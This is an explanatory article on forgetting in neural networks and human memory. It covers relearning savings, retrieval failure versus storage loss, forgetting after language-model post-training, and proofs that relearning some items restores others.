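# Recovering forgotten knowledge in neural networks: relearning, hidden storage and what fine-tuning removes

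## What has a network lost when its score on an old task falls?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a second list b, applies a simple function f, and passes the result, h = f(Wx + b), to the next layer. The last layer's output is the network's answer.

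Training starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. A program shows the network some examples, measures the error L of its answers, and calculates for every weight w whether a slight increase would raise or lower L. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The rule uses only the error on the current examples, so any change to older abilities is a side effect.

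Developers train a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as sample requests paired with good replies (instruction tuning). Post-training is everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. After any of these later stages, a model may do worse on something it used to do well. Researchers call this drop in performance forgetting, whatever its cause.

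### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem got its name from a very small experiment in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (McCloskey and Cohen, 1989). McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the seventeen sums that add one to a digit, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. Once it knew them all, they trained it on the corresponding sums with two. Within one to five rounds of this training, its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 percent to 20 percent. Five rounds later it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. McCloskey and Cohen changed many parts of the set-up, but the network still forgot the old sums.

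People forget much less abruptly under similar conditions. In experiments in the 1950s, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives, and their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. This difference mattered because psychologists were using such networks as models of human memory. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested networks on another standard memory task, which presents items one after another and then tests retention. These networks also rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones.

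The score on the old task falls because the same weights serve every task. The weights together can be treated as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. In one region of that space the network gets the ones sums right, and in another it gets the twos sums right. Training on the twos alone moves the point into the second region, and nothing keeps it inside the first. Mixing some old examples into the new training (replay) reduces forgetting considerably, which suggests that lack of capacity is not the main problem.

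### One score, two causes

We can't tell from the collapse in the old score alone whether the network has lost its knowledge of the sums. An even smaller network shows why.

Suppose a network stores the correct answers to a hundred questions as nonzero numbers, a₁ to a₁₀₀, and its output for question i is g × aᵢ. The weight g equals 1, so every output is correct. If new training sets g to 0, every output becomes 0 and the score falls from 100 percent to 0. If the training instead leaves g at 1 and sets all the a's to 0, the outputs and the score are the same. But in the first case resetting g to 1 would restore all hundred answers, while in the second the network would have to learn them all again.

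A score measures a network's output on one kind of prompt at one moment. Suppose the network has one gate for questions asked on their own and another for questions that follow a worked example. If training closes only the first gate, the network would fail the questions asked on their own but, with the same weights, still pass when they follow a worked example.

Forgetting is a storage loss if the information is gone from the weights, and a retrieval failure if the information is still there but ordinary inputs no longer bring it out. Psychologists made this distinction for human memory long before anyone applied it to networks. It is less sharp than the names suggest, because the gate g is itself a weight, and a network with g = 0 has lost the original value of g. The two cases differ in how much has to be restored.

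*An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the same ambiguity with an example from language learning. A system that knows Spanish studies Italian, and its Spanish gets worse. The new training may have changed the system's general concept of verb conjugation, or the system may have kept that concept and lost only the link between the word "eres" and the second person of "to be". Goodfellow and colleagues then looked for something like this in networks that recognise handwritten digits, training them first with the pixels scrambled in one order and then in another. The efficient solution would be to relearn which pixels make up a penstroke and leave the later layers alone. But in the best network the first layer's weights looked much the same before and after the second task, so they concluded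 that the higher layers had adapted instead, which suggests that one can't safely guess from the task where a network will change.

The old-task score also depends on when it is measured. Their networks produced a series of trade-offs between old-task and new-task error, one after each pass through the new data, and a single final score shows only one of them.

### How much post-training costs a language model

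Forgetting is most severe in the arithmetic networks. For language models, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It compares nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after some stage of post-training, on twelve public multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning.

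They object that earlier work compared averages, which can hide forgetting. A model that forgets one American president and learns another has the same average as before. So they count question by question. Forgetting is the share of all questions that the model got right before and gets wrong after. They call the share that went from wrong to right "backward transfer".

Take a model that gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right before training and 70 after, with 12 answers turned wrong and 12 turned right. The average has not moved, and forgetting is 12 percent. Some of that is luck. If a model picks at random whenever it does not know, one guess in four succeeds, so 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky right ones. With k options and accuracy A, Harmon and colleagues estimate the accidental losses as

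(1 − A before) / (k − 1) × (1 − A after)

which here is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percent. Subtracting it leaves 9.

This correction may well be too small. It assumes that the lucky answers are no more likely than the others to be wrong the second time. But the model probably still has to guess at the questions it guessed at before training, and a fresh guess among four options is wrong three times in four. If the model guessed afresh, 7.5 of the 10 lucky answers would on average become wrong with no change in knowledge. Real models don't guess afresh each time, and one of the measured pairs gives a rough idea of the noise that remains. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training left INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, largely unchanged, and they measured 1.3 percent forgetting and 1.4 percent gain for it. Smaller models know less and guess more, so their noise should be larger.

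The table gives the range across models for each kind of training, as a percentage of all questions and after the correction for chance.

| Training stage (Harmon and colleagues) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
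| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| The same, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

In instruction tuning, the losses and gains nearly cancel, so averages had hidden them. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, lost 8.2 percent of the answers and gained 11.0 percent. By the same guessing model, it had truly known 58.6 percent beforehand, so it lost about one in seven of those. The losses were smallest in mathematics (4.2 percent) and largest in a category labelled culture (16.5 percent), though the culture figure is weak evidence because it comes from just two tasks, on sports and film recommendations. Larger models usually lost somewhat less. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-weight model trained heavily on mathematics, had one of the largest losses, at 28.8 percent out of a possible 54.5.

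Some of this forgetting is serious, but it is far less severe than the arithmetic network's fall to zero, and Harmon and colleagues judge most of it low to moderate. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a guide to common practice rather than to the newest systems.

When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found that models trained on code often put the answer to an ordinary question inside a block of Python. Others replied with a number where the test required a letter. The coding versions of Qwen2.5 seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given a bare question in chat format, but much of the forgetting disappeared when a few worked examples came before the question. This is the same effect as in the network with two gates, but in full-scale models. Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure can count a failure to retrieve knowledge as forgetting,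 and that many of the gains probably reflect easier access to things the model already knew. The middle column of the table is therefore closer to an upper limit on what training removed than to an estimate of it.

### Looking beneath the score

Researchers have four main ways of searching for knowledge that a test no longer shows:

- Relearning: they train the network briefly on old or related material and watch how much of the ability returns, and how fast.
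- Changed prompts: they leave the weights alone and ask in a different way.
- Probes: they train a simple classifier on the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass along, to see whether these still carry the answer.
- Edits of the weights: they undo part of what the new training changed and test again.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studies spurious forgetting, which is a drop in performance without loss of the underlying knowledge. It takes the difference between the weights before and after training and removes the strongest direction from that difference.

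Relearning is the oldest of the four, and it comes with a measure. Savings is the share of the original effort that a learner is spared the second time:

savings = (effort to learn first − effort to relearn) / effort to learn first

If a network needs 20 passes through some material to reach a given standard, and 12 to reach it again after forgetting, the savings are (20 − 12) / 20, or 40 percent. Savings are zero if relearning takes as long as the original learning, and negative if it takes longer. The measure is attractive because it can detect a memory in a learner who gets every question wrong.

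The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the relearning method in his 1885 book on memory. For seven months, with himself as the only subject, he learned rows of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and learned them again. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated the experiment with Dros, then 22, as the subject. Dros spent about 70 hours on 69 lists, each with eight rows of thirteen syllables, murmuring them at 150 beats a minute until he could produce each row once without a mistake.

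| Interval before relearning | Savings, Ebbinghaus | Savings, Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1 hour | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 9 hours | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 1 day | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 2 days | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 6 days | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 31 days | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The two curves have the same shape, steep in the first hours and much flatter afterwards, until the last row. Dros's value there is uncertain because three defensible calculations give rather different results. It is 0.04 counting repetitions and 0.09 counting seconds. Dros also became slower at learning new lists over the weeks, by about 2.7 seconds per list each day, and when Murre and Dros correct for this the value rises to 0.14, which is still below Ebbinghaus's.

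Savings compares a learner with its earlier self, so it isolates memory only if the learner's general learning speed has stayed the same. Ebbinghaus and Dros both practised beforehand to steady their speed.

Savings scores are also uninformative for very easy material. If someone can learn a row in one pass, relearning it takes one pass too, whether or not any memory of it has survived. Murre and Dros describe this as perfect savings, although by their own definition equal effort gives zero savings.

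Psychologists largely dropped savings in the twentieth century because they found it less reliable than other measures, but it has had some defenders since. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, proved that savings does not depend on how strongly the learner encoded the material, whereas recall curves do, so that badly learned material seems to fade more slowly at first. This gives savings an advantage for comparing two memories of unequal strength.

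Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the measure to neural networks in 1989, the year of the arithmetic experiment. They showed that a network that appeared from its answers to have forgotten everything could often relearn the material very quickly. Later experiments found some deeper forgetting. The assumption that learning speed stays constant is also much harder to defend for a network than for Dros. A network first learns the material from random weights or those left by earlier training, but it relearns the material after further training, which may have made it faster at learning anything similar. Distinguishing this effect from memory requires giving the same training to a comparable network that never learned the material.

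## How can lost knowledge be told from knowledge that cannot be reached?

A single test can't distinguish storage loss from retrieval failure, but a second test with a better cue might, because a cue can only bring back information that is still stored. A fair comparison requires people who learned the same material under the same conditions and differ only in how they are tested.

### Memories that a cue brings back

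Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, ran this comparison with 929 high-school students. The students heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once, with a category name before each word or small group of words, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". They then wrote down all the words they could remember, half of each class on a sheet of blank lines and the other half on a sheet with the category names on it. Both halves had had the same experience until then, so on average they had the same words in memory.

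The category names helped most with the list of 48 words from 48 categories. Students who saw the names recalled about 35 words, and the others about 16. Some of this could be guessing, since anyone who reads "weapons" might write "bomb". Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on one of the lists where the names had helped least. Students with the names wrote down 3.1 more words than students without them. Based on how often people produce such words in free association, only 0.16 of the extra words should have matched the list by luck, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words.

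The category names helped by giving students access to whole categories. When students remembered at least one word from a category, they recalled an average of 2.32 words from it, whether or not its name was on the sheet. Losing access to a category resembles breaking the weight g in the hundred-question network, where one broken link blocks access to many items.

Tulving and Pearlstone called information "available" if it is in memory and "accessible" if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They didn't claim that nothing is ever lost, and their results don't rule out that some of the studied words had decayed.

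Access also varies when the cues stay the same. Koriat (2000) describes a later experiment by Tulving in which people tried to recall a list three times in a row, and only about half of the words came back all three times. Recognition tests also miss some of what people know. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they could recall them perfectly twice. They then failed to recognise about 10 percent of the words they had learned.

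### Savings without recognition

In 1978 the psychologist Thomas Nelson looked for traces of material that people could neither recall nor recognise. In his method, people learn pairs of numbers and nouns, such as 44 with "book" and 96 with "chair". Some time later, the experimenter tests them to find the pairs they have forgotten. The experimenter leaves some of these pairs unchanged and reshuffles the rest, so that 44 now goes with "chair" and 96 with "book". People then study both the unchanged and the reshuffled pairs.

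The reshuffled pairs are a good control because they consist of equally familiar numbers and nouns, and the same person learns them on the same day. If the old pairs are still easier to learn, the person probably retains some memory of which number went with which noun. Nelson found such savings even for pairs that people had failed to recognise.

Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, suspected that Nelson's experiment favoured a savings test based on recall over a recognition test, because the subjects had originally learned to recall the nouns. Groninger and Groninger therefore trained 35 students to recognise the pairs instead, and waited two to four weeks. Of the old pairs that the students could then neither recall nor recognise, they recalled 38.3 percent after one more look, compared with 25.3 percent of reshuffled pairs.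 When the students had unlimited time to answer, the gap shrank to 38.3 against 31.3 percent and was only just statistically significant.

These gaps may exaggerate how much memory was left, because a lingering link between 44 and "book" could make it harder to learn 44 with "chair". But the link could only interfere if it had survived.

### Reactivating a lost memory in mice

Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, bypassed ordinary cues. They altered mice so that brain cells active during learning would make a light-sensitive protein, which allowed the experimenters to switch those cells on with blue light. They then gave the mice electric shocks in a particular box, which tagged the active cells in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memories of places. Immediately afterwards, they injected some of the mice with anisomycin,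 a drug that stops cells from making new proteins and so keeps a fresh memory from stabilising.

The next day, back in the box, the mice without the drug froze in fear, and the drugged mice froze much less. A day later, Ryan and colleagues put the mice in a different box and shone light on the tagged cells. Both groups froze about equally when the light was on, and neither froze when it was off. On the third day, in the original box, the drugged mice again showed little fear.

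Shining light on tagged cells isn't frightening in itself. It did not make mice freeze if they had visited the box without getting a shock, or if Ryan and colleagues had disrupted their hippocampus during the shocks so that the memory never formed properly.

In untreated mice, the tagged cells received stronger connections than their neighbours. The drug removed this physical trace of the memory, but tagged cells in one part of the hippocampus still connected preferentially to tagged cells in the next. Ryan and colleagues propose that this pattern of connections holds the memory, and that the extra strength makes the memory retrievable. *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2018) calls a memory "silent" if light can retrieve it but natural cues can't.

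However, the experiment doesn't show that the whole memory survived. The tag, made during learning, records which cells took part, and the light uses that record. The brain itself only had to retain the pathway from those cells to fear.

### Are memories permanent?

Many people believe that the brain stores every experience permanently. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, 84 percent of the psychologists in a survey by Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus held this view, which the Loftuses disputed in *On the permanence of stored information in the human brain* (1980). In *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, Simons and Chabris (2011) found that 48 percent of Americans thought memory was permanent, and they list this among the beliefs that conflict with expert consensus.

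Part of the argument that memories are permanent came from brain surgery. Electrical stimulation during operations seemed to bring back vivid memories, which for a time impressed some surgeons and memory researchers, according to Macmillan Learning's *Is Our Past Experience "All There?"* But a vivid scene may be partly or wholly invented, and even an accurate one would show only that this particular memory had survived.

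The case for real loss rests largely on how memories change. Loftus (2017), in *Eavesdropping on Memory*, reports that information suggested to someone about an event can merge with their memory of the event. Suppose a witness saw a stop sign, heard someone mention a yield sign, and now remembers a yield sign. The new version may have overwritten the old one, or the old one may still be stored. Failing to retrieve the old version can't refute the belief that memories are permanent, because there is always another cue to try. Even if a cue did retrieve it, that wouldn't show that memories in general are permanent.

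Ryan suggests in *Where is the engram* that many cases of amnesia after Alzheimer's disease, stroke or head injury are probably failures of access too. That seems a lot to infer from mice with drug-induced amnesia, especially since Alzheimer's disease also kills brain cells.

### What "stored" can mean in a network

Neural networks can lose knowledge completely, since setting all the weights to zero destroys everything stored in them. It is much harder to tell what remains after ordinary training. All of a network's knowledge is in its weights, and researchers can read every weight exactly, but nobody can look through a billion numbers and tell whether they contain a particular fact, such as someone's birthday.

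The word "stored" is only useful if it refers to something a researcher can test. Asking whether the old information is recoverable in principle doesn't help, because by that standard ordinary training would never erase anything. With exact arithmetic and small enough steps, someone who had all the new training data could run gradient descent backwards and recover the old weights. There are three main candidates for a testable definition.

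**A probe can decode the knowledge.** In the hundred-question network with g = 0, the number aᵢ is still present just before the output, so a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, could read the answer there. A probe can also succeed when the weights don't store the answer, because the activations may carry information from the input or the probe may have learned the answers from its own training examples. Researchers should therefore test the probe on items it wasn't trained on, and compare it with the same probe on a network that never learned the material. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

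One test is whether the network relearns the knowledge faster than a control does. This may detect traces too weak or too scattered for a probe to find. But relearning gives the network the answer, so faster relearning is less direct evidence that the knowledge was still stored.

**A procedure restores the knowledge without supplying any information about it.** This is the strongest evidence of the three, because the answers can't have come from the procedure. Resetting g to 1 is an example, since a single number couldn't have contained a hundred answers. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* gives an example from a trained network, where recall of a set of old facts collapsed, then partly returned during training on new facts alone.

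Restored knowledge may have come from the intervention rather than from the network. Copying the old weights back restores all the old knowledge but proves nothing about the new weights. Removing one direction from a weight change is a much smaller intervention, but in a large network one direction still consists of thousands of numbers, and the researcher needs the old weights to calculate them. So it matters how much information the intervention adds compared with how much knowledge it restores. Failed attempts at restoration don't prove that the knowledge is lost, since perhaps nobody has tried the right method yet.

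### From fast relearning to surviving storage

Relearning is the most widely used of these tests, so it is worth spelling out the argument behind it:

1. After new training, the network fails on an old fact.
2. It then learns the fact in fewer steps than a control network that never learned it.
3. Nothing else about the two networks would make one of them learn this fact faster.
4. So learning the fact the first time left something in the weights that speeds up relearning.
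5. What it left is information about the fact itself.
6. So the network still had the fact in storage, at least in part, when it failed.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements. Step 4 follows from 2 and 3 if past training can affect relearning only through the weights. That condition can fail because many training programs also keep running averages of recent gradients, so Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, cleared them before every relearning run. Most of the doubt is about steps 3 and 5.

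One objection is that the network may relearn faster than a control only because it has retained the format of the answers. Suppose it learned a set of birthdays and then trained on computer code, so that it now answers every question with code. A few relearning steps may be enough to make it answer these questions with dates again, which makes every date more likely, including the right one. A control that has never seen such questions will take longer because it has to learn the format as well.

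The remedy, as in Nelson's work, is to train the control on the same names, dates and sentence patterns but never on the right pairing. Zhou did this in a small language model with invented facts, one of which was that the element of someone called Myrorak is zoridium. The control was trained on text about Myrorak and text about zoridium, but never on text about the two together. The model trained on the actual fact still relearned it faster, though the advantage was modest.

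Even with this control, step 5 isn't quite secure, because learning about Myrorak's element may have made the network better at learning any answer to that question. One could check this by teaching both networks a wrong answer. If the network with the earlier training learns that faster too, its advantage doesn't come from a memory of zoridium. Zhou ran the reverse test and found no sign that first learning a wrong answer helped models learn the right one. Zhou doesn't claim to have found where or how the model stores a fact.

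Another objection is that later training may have made the network faster at learning in general. Researchers can check this by teaching it new facts of the same kind alongside the old ones. If it learns both equally quickly, the speed is not evidence that it remembered the old ones. If later training has instead made the network slower to learn, as happened to Dros, savings will underestimate what it has kept.

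The last objection is that relearning teaches the material again. Any capable network will know the answers after enough training steps, so a high final score is not evidence that the knowledge was still stored. Fast relearning is some evidence, for the reasons above, but a better method is to retrain the network on some of the old items and test it only on the others.

### Why random facts make a better test than skills

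Testing on held-out items only works if the network can't infer them from the relearning data. Random birthdays are ideal for this. Suppose a network once knew the birthdays of 1,000 invented people, with each date drawn at random from the 365 days of the year. It now gets none of them right, and a researcher retrains it on 100. The dates are independent, so those 100 contain no information about the other 900:

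P(held-out birthday | the 100 retrained birthdays) = 1/365

A network that guessed would get about 2 or 3 of the 900 right. If it gets 600 right, almost all of those dates must have been in its weights before the retraining, because they weren't anywhere else. The retraining may still have been necessary to bring them out.

Suppose a network once knew how to add three-digit numbers, and retraining it on a few thousand sums restores its accuracy on other sums. The network may have recovered its old knowledge, but because addition follows a rule, it may instead have learned the rule again from the examples. Telling these apart requires a control network that never learned addition before receiving the same retraining, and the original network has to outperform it. The control should also match the original in everything else that helps with addition, such as its grasp of digits and counting.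 Such a control is hard to make because training that teaches one skill usually teaches parts of others.

Real facts fall in between. A model may be able to guess a person's nationality from their name, and a famous person's birthday may appear in the new training data. Even invented facts can be guessed if there are few possible answers. Each of Zhou's questions had eight possible answers, and the untrained model already ranked the intended one first for 12.6 percent of the candidate facts, almost exactly the one in eight expected by chance. Zhou dropped those facts before the experiment.

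Random facts may not behave like skills. A network can lose one birthday and keep the rest, whereas a skill probably depends on many parts that work together. Good evidence that birthdays survive a particular kind of training is therefore only weak evidence that a skill would survive it.

### Partial survival

The question of whether a network has lost a fact or merely can't reach it often has no clean answer, because part of the fact may survive. A network that gets a birthday wrong may still favour the right month. A random date contains log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information. If the network can narrow it down to 30 equally likely days, it is missing log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits. It therefore retains about 3.6 bits, even though it scores zero on that question.

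The human data also suggest that people retain more of some memories than of others. In Groninger and Groninger's experiment, savings were larger for pairs that students could still recognise but not recall. After one more look, students recalled 60 percent of these old pairs and 27 percent of the reshuffled ones, though there were only 84 such pairs in all.

Access also comes in degrees. One fact may return when someone rewords the question, another after a small change to the weights, and a third only after hundreds of steps of retraining. The more help a network needs, the less it means to say that the knowledge was there all along. If the help must contain nearly as much information as the network recovers, the network has in effect learned the material again.

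Loss and concealment can also happen at the same time. In the simplified network from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, new training shifts the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hides many of them. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up. Early on, undoing the common shift brings back most of the hidden facts, but doing so helps less as training continues.

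## Why can relearning a few old items bring back the others?

Researchers found in the 1980s that when small networks relearn some forgotten items, they also recover others they haven't practised again. In the birthday test, gradient descent reduces the error only on the 100 retrained dates, so it isn't obvious why the other 900 should improve.

### Recovery in small networks

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network with 10 inputs, a middle layer of 100 units and 10 outputs. They taught it 100 pairs of random ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s, so that it produced the second string when given the first. This took 1,300 passes through the pairs. They then trained it for 400 passes on five new pairs, which made its answers to the old pairs less accurate.

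When Hinton and Plaut retrained the network on 50 of the old pairs, the error on the other 50 at first fell almost as fast as the error on the retrained 50. Much the same happened when they retrained it on only 10 pairs and tested it on the other 90. They credit Hinton and Sejnowski with first describing the effect in 1986.

They compare it to cleaning up blurred photographs. Someone with a sharp and a blurred picture of the same scene can work out what the blur did and undo it in other pictures from the same camera. Similarly, the new training had disturbed weights that all the old pairs used. Retraining on some of the pairs pushed those weights back towards their old values, which helped the others too.

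Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, asked whether a network relearns forgotten items faster than it learns new ones. They rebuilt McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network and trained it for 40 rounds on the ones sums and then 40 on the twos, after which it got only 12.5 percent of the ones right. They then trained it on the ones together with the threes, which it had never seen. After three rounds, it got 86.3 percent of the ones right, and after five, 97.5 percent.

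This rapid return is weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because the network did about as well on the threes over those five rounds. An advantage for the ones appeared only over the longer span of the first 25 rounds. The ones and threes were equally hard for a fresh network, so Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that the original network had kept something from its first training on the ones. A fresh network that learned the twos first would have been a better control, since learning the twos might have made one of the other sets easier.

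They also argued that forgetting looked so catastrophic partly because McCloskey and Cohen had taught the sums in strict blocks. When Hetherington and Seidenberg phased new sums in and old ones out gradually, the network still got 91 percent of the sums involving 1 right 35 rounds after it had last practised them. They warned that a few simulations of a toy problem can't show how serious forgetting is in general.

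In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, Atkins and Murre (1998) criticised earlier explanations for not properly separating recovery from generalisation. Recovery depends on the network having learned the items before, whereas a network generalises when, for example, it picks up the rule of addition from a few sums. They found that networks with a middle layer could recover unpractised items even where there was no generalisation. Across different learning conditions, recovery was greater when the weights moved further back towards their old values, as Hinton and Plaut's explanation predicts.

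### The free-lunch proof

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that this recovery happens on average in a very simple network if forgetting consists of random changes to the weights. They called it a free lunch because the other items improve without practice.

Their network has n weights and a single output, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Each old item pairs an input x with a target d. There are no more items than weights, so some set of weights w₀ gets every item right. The argument then goes as follows:

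1. Forgetting adds random noise v, which is equally likely to point in any direction, so the weights become w₀ + v. The output for each item is now wrong by v·x, and its squared error is (v·x)².
2. The network relearns some of the items, set A₁. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by multiples of the inputs in A₁, so the weights can only move along those inputs.
3. Split v into p, which is a combination of the inputs in A₁, and q, which is perpendicular to all of them. Only p causes errors on A₁, because q·x = 0 for each of its items. Relearning therefore removes p and leaves q, so the weights end at w₀ + q. This is the closest point at which every item in A₁ is correct.
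4. For an item in the untouched set A₂, the squared error goes from (p·x + q·x)² to (q·x)². It falls by (p·x)² + 2(p·x)(q·x).
5. The term (p·x)² is never negative. The other term can be, but p·x and q·x are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so it averages to zero. The expected error on A₂ therefore can't rise.

The gain on an untouched item depends on how much its input overlaps with the inputs in A₁. On average, the item's error falls by a fraction c, the share of its input's squared length that lies along those inputs. If its input is orthogonal (at right angles) to all of them, c is zero and relearning doesn't change the item's error.

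If the inputs point in random directions, c averages n₁/n, where n₁ is the number of relearned items and n is the number of weights. Relearning 90 of 100 items removes on average 90 percent of the error on the other 10 in a network with 100 weights, but only 9 percent in a network with 1,000 weights.

Suppose a network has two weights and learns two items. Item 1 has input (1, 0) and target 3, and item 2 has input (0.6, 0.8) and target 5. The weights w₀ = (3, 4) get both right. After noise is added to the weights, the network relearns item 1. This changes only the first weight, because the second component of item 1's input is 0.

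| Noise v | Weights after forgetting | Squared error on item 2 | Weights after relearning item 1 | Squared error on item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (4, 4.5) | 1.00 | (3, 4.5) | 0.16 |
| (1, −0.5) | (4, 3.5) | 0.04 | (3, 3.5) | 0.16 |

Relearning item 1 removes most of the error on item 2 with the noise in the top row, but makes item 2 worse with the noise in the bottom row. In the bottom row, the changes in the two weights had shifted the output for item 2 by 0.6 and −0.4, which nearly cancelled. Relearning item 1 removed the 0.6 shift and left the −0.4.

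In this example, about 39 percent of noise directions make item 2 worse, but the average error still falls by 36 percent (0.6²). Stone and Jupp put the chance of improvement in a two-weight network at 68 percent, averaged over random pairs of inputs. This chance approaches 100 percent as the network grows, provided that the relearned and untouched sets grow with it.

However, that near-certainty applies to the total error on the untouched set, and individual items can still get worse. If a large network relearns half as many random items as it has weights, the total error on the untouched items should fall by about half, but by the same reasoning roughly 35 percent of them end up with a larger error than before.

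The formula also helps explain why Hinton and Plaut saw so much recovery. Random strings of 0s and 1s overlap a great deal because none of their entries are negative. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.5, so a small step of retraining on one item helps another about a quarter (0.5²) as much as practising that other item directly would. With 50 items in training, an unpractised item gets 50 such quarters, and a practised one gets its own full share plus 49 quarters. Hinton and Plaut calculated the ratio for a network without a middle layer:

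(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 12.5 / 13.25 = 0.94

With 10 items in training, the same formula gives 0.77. These figures apply only to the very start of retraining. Hinton and Plaut found that the benefit to unpractised items shrinks as retraining goes on, probably because retraining first corrects the errors that all the items share, and the errors that remain are specific to each item.

Stone and Jupp acknowledge that the proof may not apply to some non-linear networks, and the networks behind language models are non-linear. If there are more items than weights, there may be no weight vector w₀ that satisfies them all, and relearning some items can then make the network worse at the others when the noise is small.

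### Learning something unrelated

A network may even recover old items while it learns new ones. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, used the same kind of network as Hinton and Plaut, with 100 random pairs as the old task. To make it forget, they trained it on five new pairs in some runs and added random noise of about the same size to the weights in others. They then trained it on five more new pairs and measured the error on the old task.

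| Cause of forgetting | Runs that improved on the old task after one pass | Later passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on five new pairs | 63.4% of 380 | Below half after the fifth pass |
| Random noise | 65.3% of 380 | Above half for all 50 passes |

Harvey and Stone explain this geometrically. Random noise moves the weights to a point on a sphere centred on the old solution. If training then moves them in a straight line towards an unrelated solution outside the sphere, the line will usually pass through the sphere first, temporarily bringing the weights closer to the old solution. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this should happen almost every time. It happened in under two-thirds of runs, so some of their assumptions must be wrong. They acknowledge that training doesn't move weights in straight lines, and that forgetting through new training may not move the weights in a random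 direction.

In the linear network, learning unrelated items removes the noise along their inputs, just as relearning old items would. But it also changes the old answers in other ways. Stone and Jupp proved that it therefore helps less on average than relearning, and it may even do harm.

Hinton suggested to Harvey and Stone that error on the old pairs might also fall simply because the new training makes the network's outputs less extreme. Suppose the correct outputs are random 0s and 1s, and a network that has forgotten everything outputs 0 or 1 each time. Half its outputs are wrong, so its average squared error is 0.5. If it output 0.5 every time, its error would fall to 0.25, even though it had recovered none of the old pairs. This might explain part of the fall in error that Hinton and Plaut saw. Counting correct answers instead of averaging errors would help to rule this out, as would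 giving the same training to a network that never learned the old pairs.

### When the weights decay instead

Whether relearning some items brings back the others depends on how the network forgot. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) models forgetting by multiplying every weight by the same number, such as 0.5, so that the weights shrink towards zero. The rest of the set-up is unchanged, but relearning some items now worsens performance on the others on average.

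The two-weight network shows how this happens. Suppose item 2 is as likely to have the target −5 as 5. For −5, the original weights have to be (3, −8.5) instead of (3, 4). Halving the weights halves the output for item 2, to 2.5 or −2.5, so its squared error is 6.25 either way. Relearning item 1 then restores the first weight from 1.5 to 3, which adds 0.9 to the output for item 2. The error falls to 2.56 if the target is 5, but rises to 11.56 if it is −5, because the output moves away from the target. The average error therefore rises from 6.25 to 7.06.

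In general, let s be the output that an untouched item would get from a network that started with all its weights at zero and learned only A₁. After the weights shrink, the output for the untouched item is too small by (1 − r)d. Relearning A₁ adds (1 − r)s to it. Because d is as likely to be negative as positive, the expected squared error changes as follows:

(1 − r)²d² → (1 − r)²(d² + s²)

It therefore rises unless s is zero. Jupp and Stone (2008) generalize this result in *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks* and prove that in large networks with random items the chance of a free lunch is close to zero.

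Stone and Jupp also simulated a network with 100 weights that had learned two sets of 50 random items. After the weights had shrunk, relearning one set raised the squared error on each item in the other set by about (1 − r)² on average. This roughly doubled the error, because the targets had an average squared size of 1.

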